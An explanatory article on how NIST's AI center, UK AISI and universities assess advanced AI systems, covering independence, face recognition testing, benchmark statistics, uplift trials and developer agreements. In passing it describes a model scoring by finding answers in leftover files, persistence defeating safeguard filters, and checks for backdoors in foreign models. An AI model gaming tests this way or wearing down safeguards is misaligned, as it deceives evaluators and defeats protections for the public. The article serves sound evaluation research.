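# NIST and universities as independent assessors of advanced AI systems

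## What counts as an independent assessment of an AI system?

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them before release to learn what the systems can do and whether they could cause serious harm. A structured test of this kind is called an evaluation. Some evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In others, experts probe the system by hand, or researchers measure how people perform with its help. Much of the published evidence about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, comes from developers' own system cards, the documents that accompany a release. A developer knows its own model best but also has the most to lose from a bad result, so governments and researchers want evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the developer.

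### Who does the testing

In the United States, the obvious public candidate is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. NIST does not regulate, but its AI center, a small unit that has had three names, tests frontier models. The Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) recorded the change the next day. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that had appeared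 in the press by 12 October, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also industry's main point of contact in government and is responsible for guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Those two roles are awkward for a tester, even if its tests are good. The center runs on $10 million a year and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

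The phrase "super intelligence" in the latest name comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" in official communications instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports Trump's explanation that the technology is "not artificial" and is "very powerful". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set, which includes a spam filter. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, and the federal label is not evidence that anyone has built one.

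The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government's main office for frontier AI. It also lacks direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. UK AISI tests whether AI systems can help with chemical, biological and cyber misuse, how they affect individuals and society, and how well they can act on their own. Both countries belong to a ten-member network of public institutes that share methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) considers third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI.

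Nonprofit evaluators outside government include METR, which the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, counts among the leading ones. Universities build benchmarks, run studies with people and employ the biologists and security researchers whose judgement many tests require. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, an account of a workshop held by three universities, argues for outside testing on the grounds that it is independent of company interests and brings a wider range of expertise. The developers of advanced AI systems include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta.

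### One assessment, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model would help a criminal gang of modest skill break into small companies and hold their data to ransom. (The case is imaginary, and so are its figures.)

An evaluator could ask whether the model can break into a network by itself, or whether people with the model do better than people with only a search engine. The second question is closer to the actual worry, but answering it requires a study with human participants, which is slow and expensive. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a literature review, points out that companies often look too little at how far a model raises human abilities. Suppose our evaluator chooses the first question, which is cheaper to answer.

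The evaluator then chooses forty practice networks as tasks, each with a known weakness and a secret string of characters that only a successful intruder should be able to read. If the evaluator copies these exercises from public hacking contests, the model may have seen the solutions in training, and a high score would reflect memory more than skill. Sealed test data, which the evaluator keeps secret so that no system can train on it, avoids this problem. But the exercises would still be unrealistic, because a practice network has no security staff watching it and the goal is clear from the start. The gang would face a messier job, so success on these exercises could overstate what the gang would achieve.

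A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. A model whose harness lets it describe commands but not run them will score close to zero, while the same model with a command line and somewhere to keep notes might do well. Attackers will probably use whatever harness works best, including ones written after the test.

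Then comes elicitation, the effort to draw out the best performance the model is capable of. The evaluator can improve the instructions, allow more computing time or simply let the model try again. More tries alone can transform the result. If the model has a chance *p* of solving a task on one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

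If *p* is 10 percent, the model solves about four of the forty tasks with one try at each, and about twenty-six with ten tries at each. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model that lacks a needed technique will fail all ten tries for the same reason. Still, the same model's score can vary widely with the number of tries. Other settings matter too. Ziosi and colleagues cite work in which results were highly sensitive to small differences in prompting and implementation, and they warn that a test may allow fewer attempts, weaker tools and less computing than the model's later users will have.

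Someone also has to decide what counts as success. If the scoring software checks only for the secret string, a model that finds the string in a leftover file gets full marks without breaking in. A model can also earn points for a failed attack if the evaluator gives partial credit for spotting the weakness.

A final score of 26 out of 40, for example, describes only how one model performed in one harness. Safety engineers define risk by combining the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and Ziosi and colleagues stress that a capability test alone cannot measure risk. One method they describe splits a scenario into steps, estimates how well attackers do at each step without AI, and then uses test scores to estimate roughly how much AI would change their chances of success.

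The gang from the earlier example has to trick an employee, which works half the time, then get from there into the company's main systems, which works one time in ten, and then extract a ransom, which works four times in ten. The gang therefore succeeds against 2 percent of its targets, or 20 companies in every 1,000. If the model raises the success rate of the middle step to three in ten, the figure rises to 60. But if the gang could already buy tools that worked three times in ten, the figure was 60 before the model existed, and the model adds no victims. The same test score is therefore consistent with anything from 40 extra victims to none, depending on which tools the gang is assumed to have already, and the test doesn't measure that.

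Two competent teams could start with the same question and reach opposite answers without either making an error. Readers can protect themselves only by knowing the choices each team made. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), therefore proposes that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge a test's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it.

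### Capability, safeguards and harm

The imaginary gang met no refusals, but real models come with safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. How well these safeguards hold is a separate question from what the model can do. A model that refuses all forty tasks scores zero whether or not it could have solved them, so the score doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

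An evaluator measuring a model's abilities needs a version that won't refuse requests. Developers frequently supply NIST's AI center with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing the safeguards themselves requires the version the public will get and a tester determined to get around the refusals. Persistence matters because even if a filter stops 99 of every 100 forbidden requests, someone who sends 100 independent variations has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

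The harm a model is likely to cause in use depends on its capability and safeguard test results, but also on other factors, such as who wants to misuse it, what they could do without it and how well their targets defend themselves. A very capable model with strong safeguards may do less damage than a weaker one with none. A good safeguard score is less reassuring for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because users can try to remove the safeguards.

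The statement "We tested the model and found it safe" could refer to any of the three. Developers' own procedures focus on the first two. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes the typical process as internal teams assessing a model's capabilities and then its mitigations. Someone must still work out what the results imply for people outside the company, and that step depends most on judgement.

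### Who controls the choices

In a self-assessment, a developer evaluates its own system and reports the results. The work can be excellent, but its weakness is that the developer makes every choice in the sequence above and also benefits from a reassuring answer.

When a developer hires outsiders to test its system, the assessment is external, but the developer may still control much of it. Ziosi and colleagues report, from studies of early audits, that many "external" assessments were really hybrids. The developer picked and paid the assessor, set the scope, and might be able to veto publication of a bad result. The Frontier Model Forum values third-party assessment as a way to confirm developers' claims, add methodological independence and supplement expertise. These are real benefits, but confirming a developer's claims is a narrower task than deciding which claims need testing.

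An evaluation is independent if the developer does not control its method, interpretation or publication. Developer funding does not by itself rule this out, since a developer could pay into a common fund and have no say over who tests its model or what they publish. A university group that takes no money from the developer would still not be independent if it needed the company's permission to release its findings.

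Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, ask for more than this. They examined twelve African evaluation projects, along with the division of work in joint international tests, and they set three conditions for independence:

1. Evaluators can use their own judgement about method and interpretation and can communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their infrastructure.
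2. They have the operational means to run tests and to repeat them.
3. Their institution has enough continuity to keep assessing systems over time.

Adan and colleagues treat all three as necessary and warn that they are "not interchangeable", as some of their own cases show. For example, Qhala, in an African-led project, published a critique of HealthBench, a benchmark for medical AI, and had full say over its analysis. But the project ran no models, and its team could not implement the alternative it proposed without infrastructure that others control.

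NIST's AI center has had the reverse problem. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reports. A definition based only on the developer's control would miss this government restriction. Adan and colleagues' first condition covers it, because the government also supplies the center's resources.

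Sunbird AI, in Uganda, had both the freedom and the money to run a study of speech recognition in African languages. It controlled the study's design, data and publication, and a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for about 20 hours of processing on high-end chips. Adan and colleagues found no record of computing secured beyond the project, so the group may have to raise money again when new models come out.

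The second and third conditions arguably describe capacity rather than independence, since a poorly funded evaluator may be as independent as a rich one. Adan and colleagues concede that the link they find between independence and control of infrastructure is partly built into their definitions. Their better argument is that an evaluator that relies on a company's free credits, which the company can decline to renew, has a reason to avoid findings that might annoy the company, even if nobody ever asks it to. The resulting standard is demanding. Adan and colleagues also compared the projects with AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum that covers access, computing, time and freedom of analysis. None of the eight evaluations to which they could apply it documented every condition for its African participants, and they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

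## How does NIST turn a test into a trusted measurement?

An evaluator can be independent of the developer and still produce a bad measurement. NIST earned its reputation for good measurement by testing older kinds of software, long before anyone asked it to evaluate a frontier model. Its face recognition tests show the method most clearly, because the task is simple and NIST has been running them since 2000.

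### The face recognition tests

A face recognition program compares two photographs and scores how similar the faces are. The user picks a threshold, and the program declares a match whenever the score is above it. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so a buyer learns little from a vendor who quotes only one of the two rates.

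NIST's procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. NIST publishes an interface, and the developer writes its program to fit. Every program then takes the same inputs and returns the same kind of output.
2. The developer sends NIST the finished program without the source code, so it gives away no trade secrets.
3. NIST runs the program on a few sample pictures and checks that it gets the same output as the developer did. Nobody can then blame a poor result on a faulty installation.
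4. NIST runs the program on its own computers, with the same time limits for everyone, on a huge set of photographs that the developer has never seen.
5. NIST sets each program's threshold so that all of them have the same rate of false positives, compares their false negatives, and publishes the results under the developers' names.

After submitting its program, a developer can't choose the photographs, repeat a poor run or keep the score private. Developers decide only whether to take part, and many do because buyers, including government agencies, look at the results.

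NIST runs other tests in the same way, including one for programs that detect whether someone has secretly tampered with an AI model. NIST's *Submission* requires developers to pack each program into a container with everything it needs to run. NIST then runs the container on a virtual machine with no network connection, so the program cannot send the test data out. If a program runs out of time on one of the models, NIST enters a probability of 0.5 for that model, the same as a coin flip.

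In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (NISTIR 8280), published in December 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST tested whether face recognition makes more errors with some demographic groups than others. They ran 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US government files: police mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits, and pictures of travellers at the border.

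False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. In the American mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had more false positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. False negative rates varied less, usually by a factor of less than 3. Several programs from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, so the training photographs may matter, but Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes.

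A single average would have hidden these differences between groups. A border agency might set its threshold so that 1 in 10,000 impostors from one group gets through. If the false positive rate for another group is a hundred times higher, 1 in 100 impostors from that group will get through at the same threshold, even though the developer could truthfully advertise the first figure.

Testing so many programs side by side also showed that differences in false positives between groups were avoidable, because some of the programs that search a whole database for a face had no detectable differences. NIST named the developers, so a buyer could find out which programs those were.

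Most of the study's photographs came from settings where an official wanted a usable picture, so the error rates are a poor guide to how the programs would perform on blurred video from a shop's security camera. NIST also tested only the programs, not how police use them. An officer's response to a false match depends on training and rules, which a test on images can't measure.

NIST also uses a looser model in its Text Retrieval Conferences (TREC), which began in 1992. It gives research groups the same large collection of documents and the same search requests, and the groups run their own search systems and send back ranked lists of documents. The collection is too large to read in full, so NIST pools the top documents from the lists and has people judge only those. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant, which somewhat penalizes a system that finds a relevant document all the others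 missed. Participants keep their software, so NIST has to trust them to run it honestly. This is reasonable for a research exercise, and NIST doesn't let participants use the results in advertising.

### What carries over to frontier models

Several features of the face recognition tests suit frontier models well. An evaluator can write test data and keep it sealed, give every model the same time and tools, report margins of error, and publish the results by name.

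The handover is the difficult part, because developers of closed models keep the parameters on their own computers and let customers send in requests. To test such a model from outside, NIST would have to send its secret questions to the company it was testing, which could in principle store them. The company might promise not to, and might keep its word, but the face recognition tests don't depend on such a promise. Open-weight models are the exception, since NIST can download them and run them on its own machines.

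Frontier models can also change after testing, whereas the face recognition program that NIST has on file will behave the same way in ten years. The developer of an online model can adjust the model, its instructions or its filters at any time without changing the name, so last month's score may be for a version that nobody can use any more.

Face recognition tests also have an answer key, since two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and the government's records usually show which. The question "how dangerous is this model?" has no answer key. An evaluator has to break it into many smaller questions, and for each one choose a harness and decide how much elicitation to do. Equal conditions are easy to arrange for face recognition but hard to arrange here, because a harness that suits one model may severely limit another. If NIST gives both models the same harness, it may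 be comparing how well each one fits that harness, but if it tunes a harness for each model, it may be comparing how much effort its staff put in.

Motives may differ too. A small face recognition company needs to rank well in NIST's tables to win contracts. A frontier developer with a famous product already has customers, so it probably has less to gain from a public ranking and more to lose.

### Sealed data for current models

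In July 2026, NIST began to rebuild the older arrangement for current AI models. The program, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), belongs to NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division and is separate from NIST's AI center. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes two ways to take part. A data provider brings an original dataset that nobody else can access and a meaningful task to perform on it, and learns how well top models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. NIST hosts the tests as a neutral third party and keeps the data sealed. It posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organization that submitted it.

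This division of labour is clever because the best test data is often held by hospitals, laboratories or public agencies that would never put it on the internet. According to its *FAQs*, NIST treats both data and models as controlled unclassified information, which is government material that isn't secret but isn't for general release.

The program opened with three tests, all on images. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. By mid-August, NIST had posted scores for one system, an open model from autumn 2025 identified only as "Example Model 1".

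| Test | What the model has to do | Trials | Measure (lower is better) | Example model, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Judge whether a measurement shows two quantum dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome variants | Check whether software has identified genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) |
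| Public safety events | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) |

(Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons, and tuning them by hand is slow and fiddly.)

The scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. NIST's *AITE Test Results* defines the genome measure as an unweighted combination of two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. If that means the plain average of the two rates, a program that answered "yes" to everything would score 0.5, because it would never miss but would always raise a false alarm. The example model scored 0.56, which is worse. The model may also do worse than a simple baseline on the quantum dot test, where it gives a probability for each of three states. If the test uses the usual definition of mean squared error and each of the experts' labels is a single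 state, a program that always gave each state a probability of one third would score about 0.22. The example model scored 0.27. NIST would help readers by printing such baselines next to the scores.

It would be unfair to make much of one demonstration model, because the current phase of the four-phase road map in NIST (2026) is mainly for practising the process with outside partners. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks. It will follow the best practices of the face recognition tests by accepting models first come, first served and publishing a leaderboard with each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty.

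But AITE gets this clarity by testing only a narrow range of tasks. Each of the three has a definite answer, and none involves hacking, weapons or a model acting on its own. NIST warns against expecting results on these few tasks to resemble results on new ones. Participation is also voluntary, so a leading developer that doubts it will do well can stay away.

### The draft guidance on benchmarks

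Companies, universities and contractors run most evaluations themselves, and NIST can only influence how they do it. On 30 January 2026 its AI center published a draft called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, or NIST AI 800-2. Software can run and score an automated benchmark without a person reading each answer. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance, written mainly for technical staff and based on the center's experience testing frontier models with American developers.

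Under NIST's draft guidance, evaluators should write down which ability they want to measure and how the result will be used before they choose a benchmark. They should also record whether the benchmark measures that ability directly or is a proxy (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). A multiple-choice virology exam, for example, is a proxy if the real question is whether a model can help someone in a laboratory. Automated benchmarks work best on structured tasks with stable answers that software can check. They are weaker on matters of taste and on anything that involves people.

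The next step is designing the test, where the draft's principles conflict. NIST wants results to be comparable across models, reflect real use and take account of cost, since a model that spends longer reasoning will often score higher. It also wants evaluators to guard against cheating. For example, a model with internet access can look up the answers, so a high score may show only that someone had posted them. But removing access makes the test less realistic, because nearly every real user has it. NIST calls this choice particularly consequential, Smith notes, but no rule can settle it for every purpose.

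The advice on running a test is to keep track of results and look for bugs. For example, researchers at Princeton found wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer service requests. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and is confident that it has is marked as both wrong and overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly every agent's predictions of its own success were more accurate, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

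NIST wants evaluators to report their uncertainty and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. It suggests that they consider publishing results for each question as well as the total. It also lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. This may be the draft's most useful advice for outsiders, because a transcript can show that a model got its score by finding the answer in a leftover file.

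The Princeton researchers like the draft's structure but think it concentrates too much on accuracy. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, trying each task five times. The same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next, even with the same task and conditions. Trivial changes to the wording of the instructions could also hurt its performance. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability hardly improved. An average score also counts all failures equally, whether an agent put its answer in the wrong format or deleted a company's database. The researchers therefore want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

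This is a strong point for anyone who wants to put an agent to work, though the researchers call their findings preliminary. It is weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, because a criminal may still find a hacking agent useful if it fails nine times in ten, while a company can't use a bookkeeping agent that fails three times in ten. Repeated runs are valuable in both cases, but evaluators of dangerous abilities should worry about rare successes rather than failures. The draft allows for this by noting that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on a model's best or worst behaviour.

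NIST closed the comment period for its January draft on 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide for third-party evaluators that covers much of the same ground and still links to the January draft. NIST has also started on a companion for organizations that need evaluations tailored to their own applications. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft of that companion, NIST AI 200-2, and NIST took comments on it until 6 October.

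### Two kinds of accuracy

Reporting uncertainty involves a difficulty that many published scores don't account for. NIST's AI center and its Information Technology Laboratory addressed it in a February 2026 report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3).

When a model gets 70 percent on a benchmark, evaluators can use that score to estimate two things. NIST uses "benchmark accuracy" for how well the model does on exactly these questions, and "generalized accuracy" for how well it would do on all the questions of this kind that someone might have written. The best estimate can be 70 percent for both, but NIST's *New Report* explains that the uncertainty differs and that evaluators often fail to specify which one they mean.

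An invented example makes the difference concrete. A benchmark has 100 questions, and a model tries each of them ten times. It always gets half of the questions right, and on each of the others it has a 40 percent chance of success per try. Its average accuracy is

(50 × 1 + 50 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.70

How far might the score move if the evaluator ran the same benchmark again? The questions stay the same, so the only source of variation is the model's luck on each try. For a question with success probability *p*, the variance of a single try is *p*(1 − *p*). That is zero for the easy questions, which always come out right, and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the hard ones. Averaging over ten tries divides it by ten, to 0.024. The variance of the overall score is the sum over all questions, divided by the square of the number of questions:

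(50 × 0 + 50 × 0.024) / 100² = 0.00012

The standard error is the square root of this, or about 0.011. A 95 percent margin is 1.96 standard errors, so the model's accuracy on this benchmark is 70 percent, plus or minus about 2 percentage points.

Now suppose the evaluator cares about all questions of this kind and regards these 100 as a random sample. A different sample might have contained 45 easy questions, or 56. Question scores of 1 and 0.4 each lie 0.3 from the average of 0.7, so the variance between questions is 0.3² = 0.09. The luck of the tries adds an average of 0.012 per question, for a total of 0.102. The variance of the overall score is then

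0.102 / 100 = 0.00102

This gives a standard error of about 0.032 and a margin of error of about 6 points. Both "70 percent, give or take 2" and "70 percent, give or take 6" are correct statements about the same thousand answers.

A common shortcut is to treat the thousand answers as independent, as if each came from a different question. The resulting margin of error, 2.8 points, is too wide for the fixed benchmark and less than half as wide as the broader claim requires.

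Rerunning the same questions also does little to support the wider claim. If the model tried each of the 100 questions a thousand times, the margin of error for the fixed benchmark would almost vanish, but the margin for questions of this kind would fall only from 6.3 points to 5.9. To halve that margin, the evaluator needs 400 questions. Evaluators are tempted to rerun old questions instead, because that takes only processing time, while writing good ones takes experts and money.

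This affects how models are ranked. NIST tested 22 frontier models and found pairs that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In each of these pairs, one model was better on the benchmark's questions, but there was not enough evidence that it would be better on similar ones. Such a gap is not enough evidence to announce the "best model at science" in a press release.

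Even the 6-point margin is probably too small, because the formula treats the questions as a random sample from a larger collection. Benchmark authors hardly ever sample this way. They write the questions they can think of and often throw out those that seem too easy. If 20 of the 100 questions are variations on one theme, the benchmark provides less information than 100 unrelated questions would. The formula also doesn't account for whether exam questions resemble the work a user has in mind.

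### Estimating ability and difficulty

A plain average gives every question the same weight and learns nothing from the pattern of right and wrong answers. NIST AI 800-3 therefore tries out generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical methods that other fields have used for decades but AI evaluators seldom do. (A "model" here means a set of equations, not an AI system.) In a simple version,

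log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = θ − *b*

*P* is the probability that an AI system answers a question correctly, θ (theta) is the system's ability, and *b* is the question's difficulty. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

The method is "linear" because it adds or subtracts ability and difficulty, and "generalized" because the result is a right or wrong answer rather than a quantity like height. It is "mixed" because it gives each AI system its own ability but treats the question difficulties as random draws from a larger population. The difficulties usually follow a bell curve in the model, and the analyst estimates its width. This curve lets the analyst generalize from the benchmark's questions to others in the same population that nobody wrote.

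Exam boards have long used a close relative, item response theory, to compare students who sat different papers. Its standard formula is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *P*, θ and *b* mean the same as before, exp is the exponential function, and *a* is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. If *a* is 1, the formula is equivalent to the previous equation. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent for any *a*. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 62 percent if *a* is 0.5, 73 percent if *a* is 1, and 88 percent if *a* is 2.

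Estimates of *a* help catch bad questions. If the estimate for a question is negative, stronger systems do worse on it than weaker ones, most likely because the answer key is wrong. The formula also shows why an easy benchmark stops being informative. The information an answer gives about ability is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is largest when the system has an even chance of answering correctly. A question it gets right 99 percent of the time gives about one twenty-fifth as much information as one it gets right half the time.

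NIST applied mixed models to the results of 22 AI systems on three well-known benchmarks. One was GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Its chemistry questions were harder for the systems than its physics and biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the systems. Different questions may be hard for people and AI systems, or the writers may have judged difficulty poorly even for people. Either way, an evaluator can't safely assume that a system that passes the "expert" questions will also pass questions labeled easier.

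Another result bears on the Princeton researchers' complaint. A group of systems averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two sets of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One set asks questions about small tables of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. On the tables, the systems answered any one question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the arguments, the questions were more alike in difficulty, but a system's answers to the same question varied more from try to try. Someone trying to fix the failures on the tables could therefore start by looking for the particular questions that cause them.

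Mixed models are attractive mainly because they often give narrower margins for the same data. But they rely on assumptions that can fail, as the invented benchmark above shows. Its questions fall into two clumps with nothing in between, which a bell curve describes poorly. The formula also can't give a definite difficulty for the half that the system always gets right, because its predicted probability never quite reaches 1. An analyst who ran the software without checking the fit might miss these problems and report a margin that was too small. NIST says that mixed models are more efficient when they are well specified, and asks evaluators to disclose their assumptions.

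The choice of method matters more when samples are small. Some tests of AI agents are so expensive that an evaluator has only a dozen or so results. *HiBayES* (2025) offers a related approach for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It also handles grouped results, such as several tries at each task and several tasks in each field. The approach is Bayesian, meaning that the analyst starts with stated assumptions about plausible values and updates them with the data. With so few results, those assumptions substantially affect the estimates, so readers need to see them.

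### Measuring help to people

Better statistics can't turn a benchmark into a test of what people can do with a model's help. The usual term for that help is uplift, and the basic calculation is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

To estimate how much a model helps people with a task, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give only one group the model, and assign both the same task. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ in talent and experience only by chance. The group without the model keeps its usual tools; otherwise, the estimate would include help that was available without the model.

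When the AI center released its benchmark draft in January 2026, NIST said that it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. On 24 November 2026 the center published a first draft on uplift studies, NIST SP 2400-801, and it is taking comments until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Evaluators therefore have no settled federal guidance on these studies yet, although their results already matter to arguments about biological weapons.

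A trial that appeared in February 2026 shows why such trials matter and how hard they are to run. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, they worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't pick a flattering outcome afterwards.

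The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant. Models of that period did very well on written biology benchmarks, so someone who saw only those scores might have expected the AI group to do far better.

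The gap may exist because a benchmark question contains everything needed to answer it, while a novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, describe the problem properly, recognize a bad answer and carry out a good one with little practical skill. A model can excel at the one step the benchmark tests and still leave the person stuck on the others. Unlike any benchmark, the trial included all these steps and compared the result with what people could do without the model.

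The result does not rule out that the models helped. With so few successes, a rough 95 percent interval for the uplift runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points, and the upper end would mean that the models nearly doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues also found hints of a benefit in the individual tasks, where the AI group did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical one by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

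This trial provides less evidence about people with training, who may know better what to ask, and even less about later models. An evaluator can run a benchmark on a new model in days, but this trial took a summer, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out. A more conclusive trial would also need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 percent success rate.

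## What has NIST's AI center tested, and what did it find?

NIST's AI center has tested far more models than it has reported on, and nearly everything the public can read comes from its assessments of foreign systems. The center tests American developers' models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also assesses foreign AI systems, including how capable they are, how many people use them, and whether they contain backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone can trigger on purpose) or spread a foreign government's views. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists both duties and says the center is expected to develop its methods with the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

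### The agreements with developers

The center made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. It later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five companies as all the major American frontier developers, though that leaves out Meta.

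The agreements let the center test a model before and after release, often in a version with weakened safeguards. The center's own mandate is for unclassified evaluations, but the agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which may be needed if the questions would reveal weapons secrets. Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the center convenes. This is sensible, since a measurement institute has little reason to employ many weapons experts.

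NIST says the agreements are for sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements" and keeping the government informed about what AI can do. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* similarly describes sustained collaboration rather than one-off testing. Both sound more like cooperation than inspection. If the center finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and the rest of the government, but nobody has to act on it. The center seems to have run tests only days before the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and Transformer reports that the results had little apparent influence on the decision.

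By 5 May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but the public could read only five reports. Two cover joint tests with UK AISI from late 2024, of an upgraded Claude model from Anthropic and of OpenAI's o1, and two cover models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The fifth, on a Chinese model called Kimi K2 Thinking, is online but missing from the center's list of publications at NIST. Even if NIST counts each of the seven models in these reports as a separate evaluation, the reports cover at most about a sixth of the total. The center doesn't appear to have published a report on an American model since the o1 report, which UK AISI dates to 18 December 2024. Two more reports on Chinese models came out in July 2026, although the administration had reportedly halted publication in June.

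### What the tests of Chinese models found

The center's September 2025 report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones the center built with universities and other agencies.

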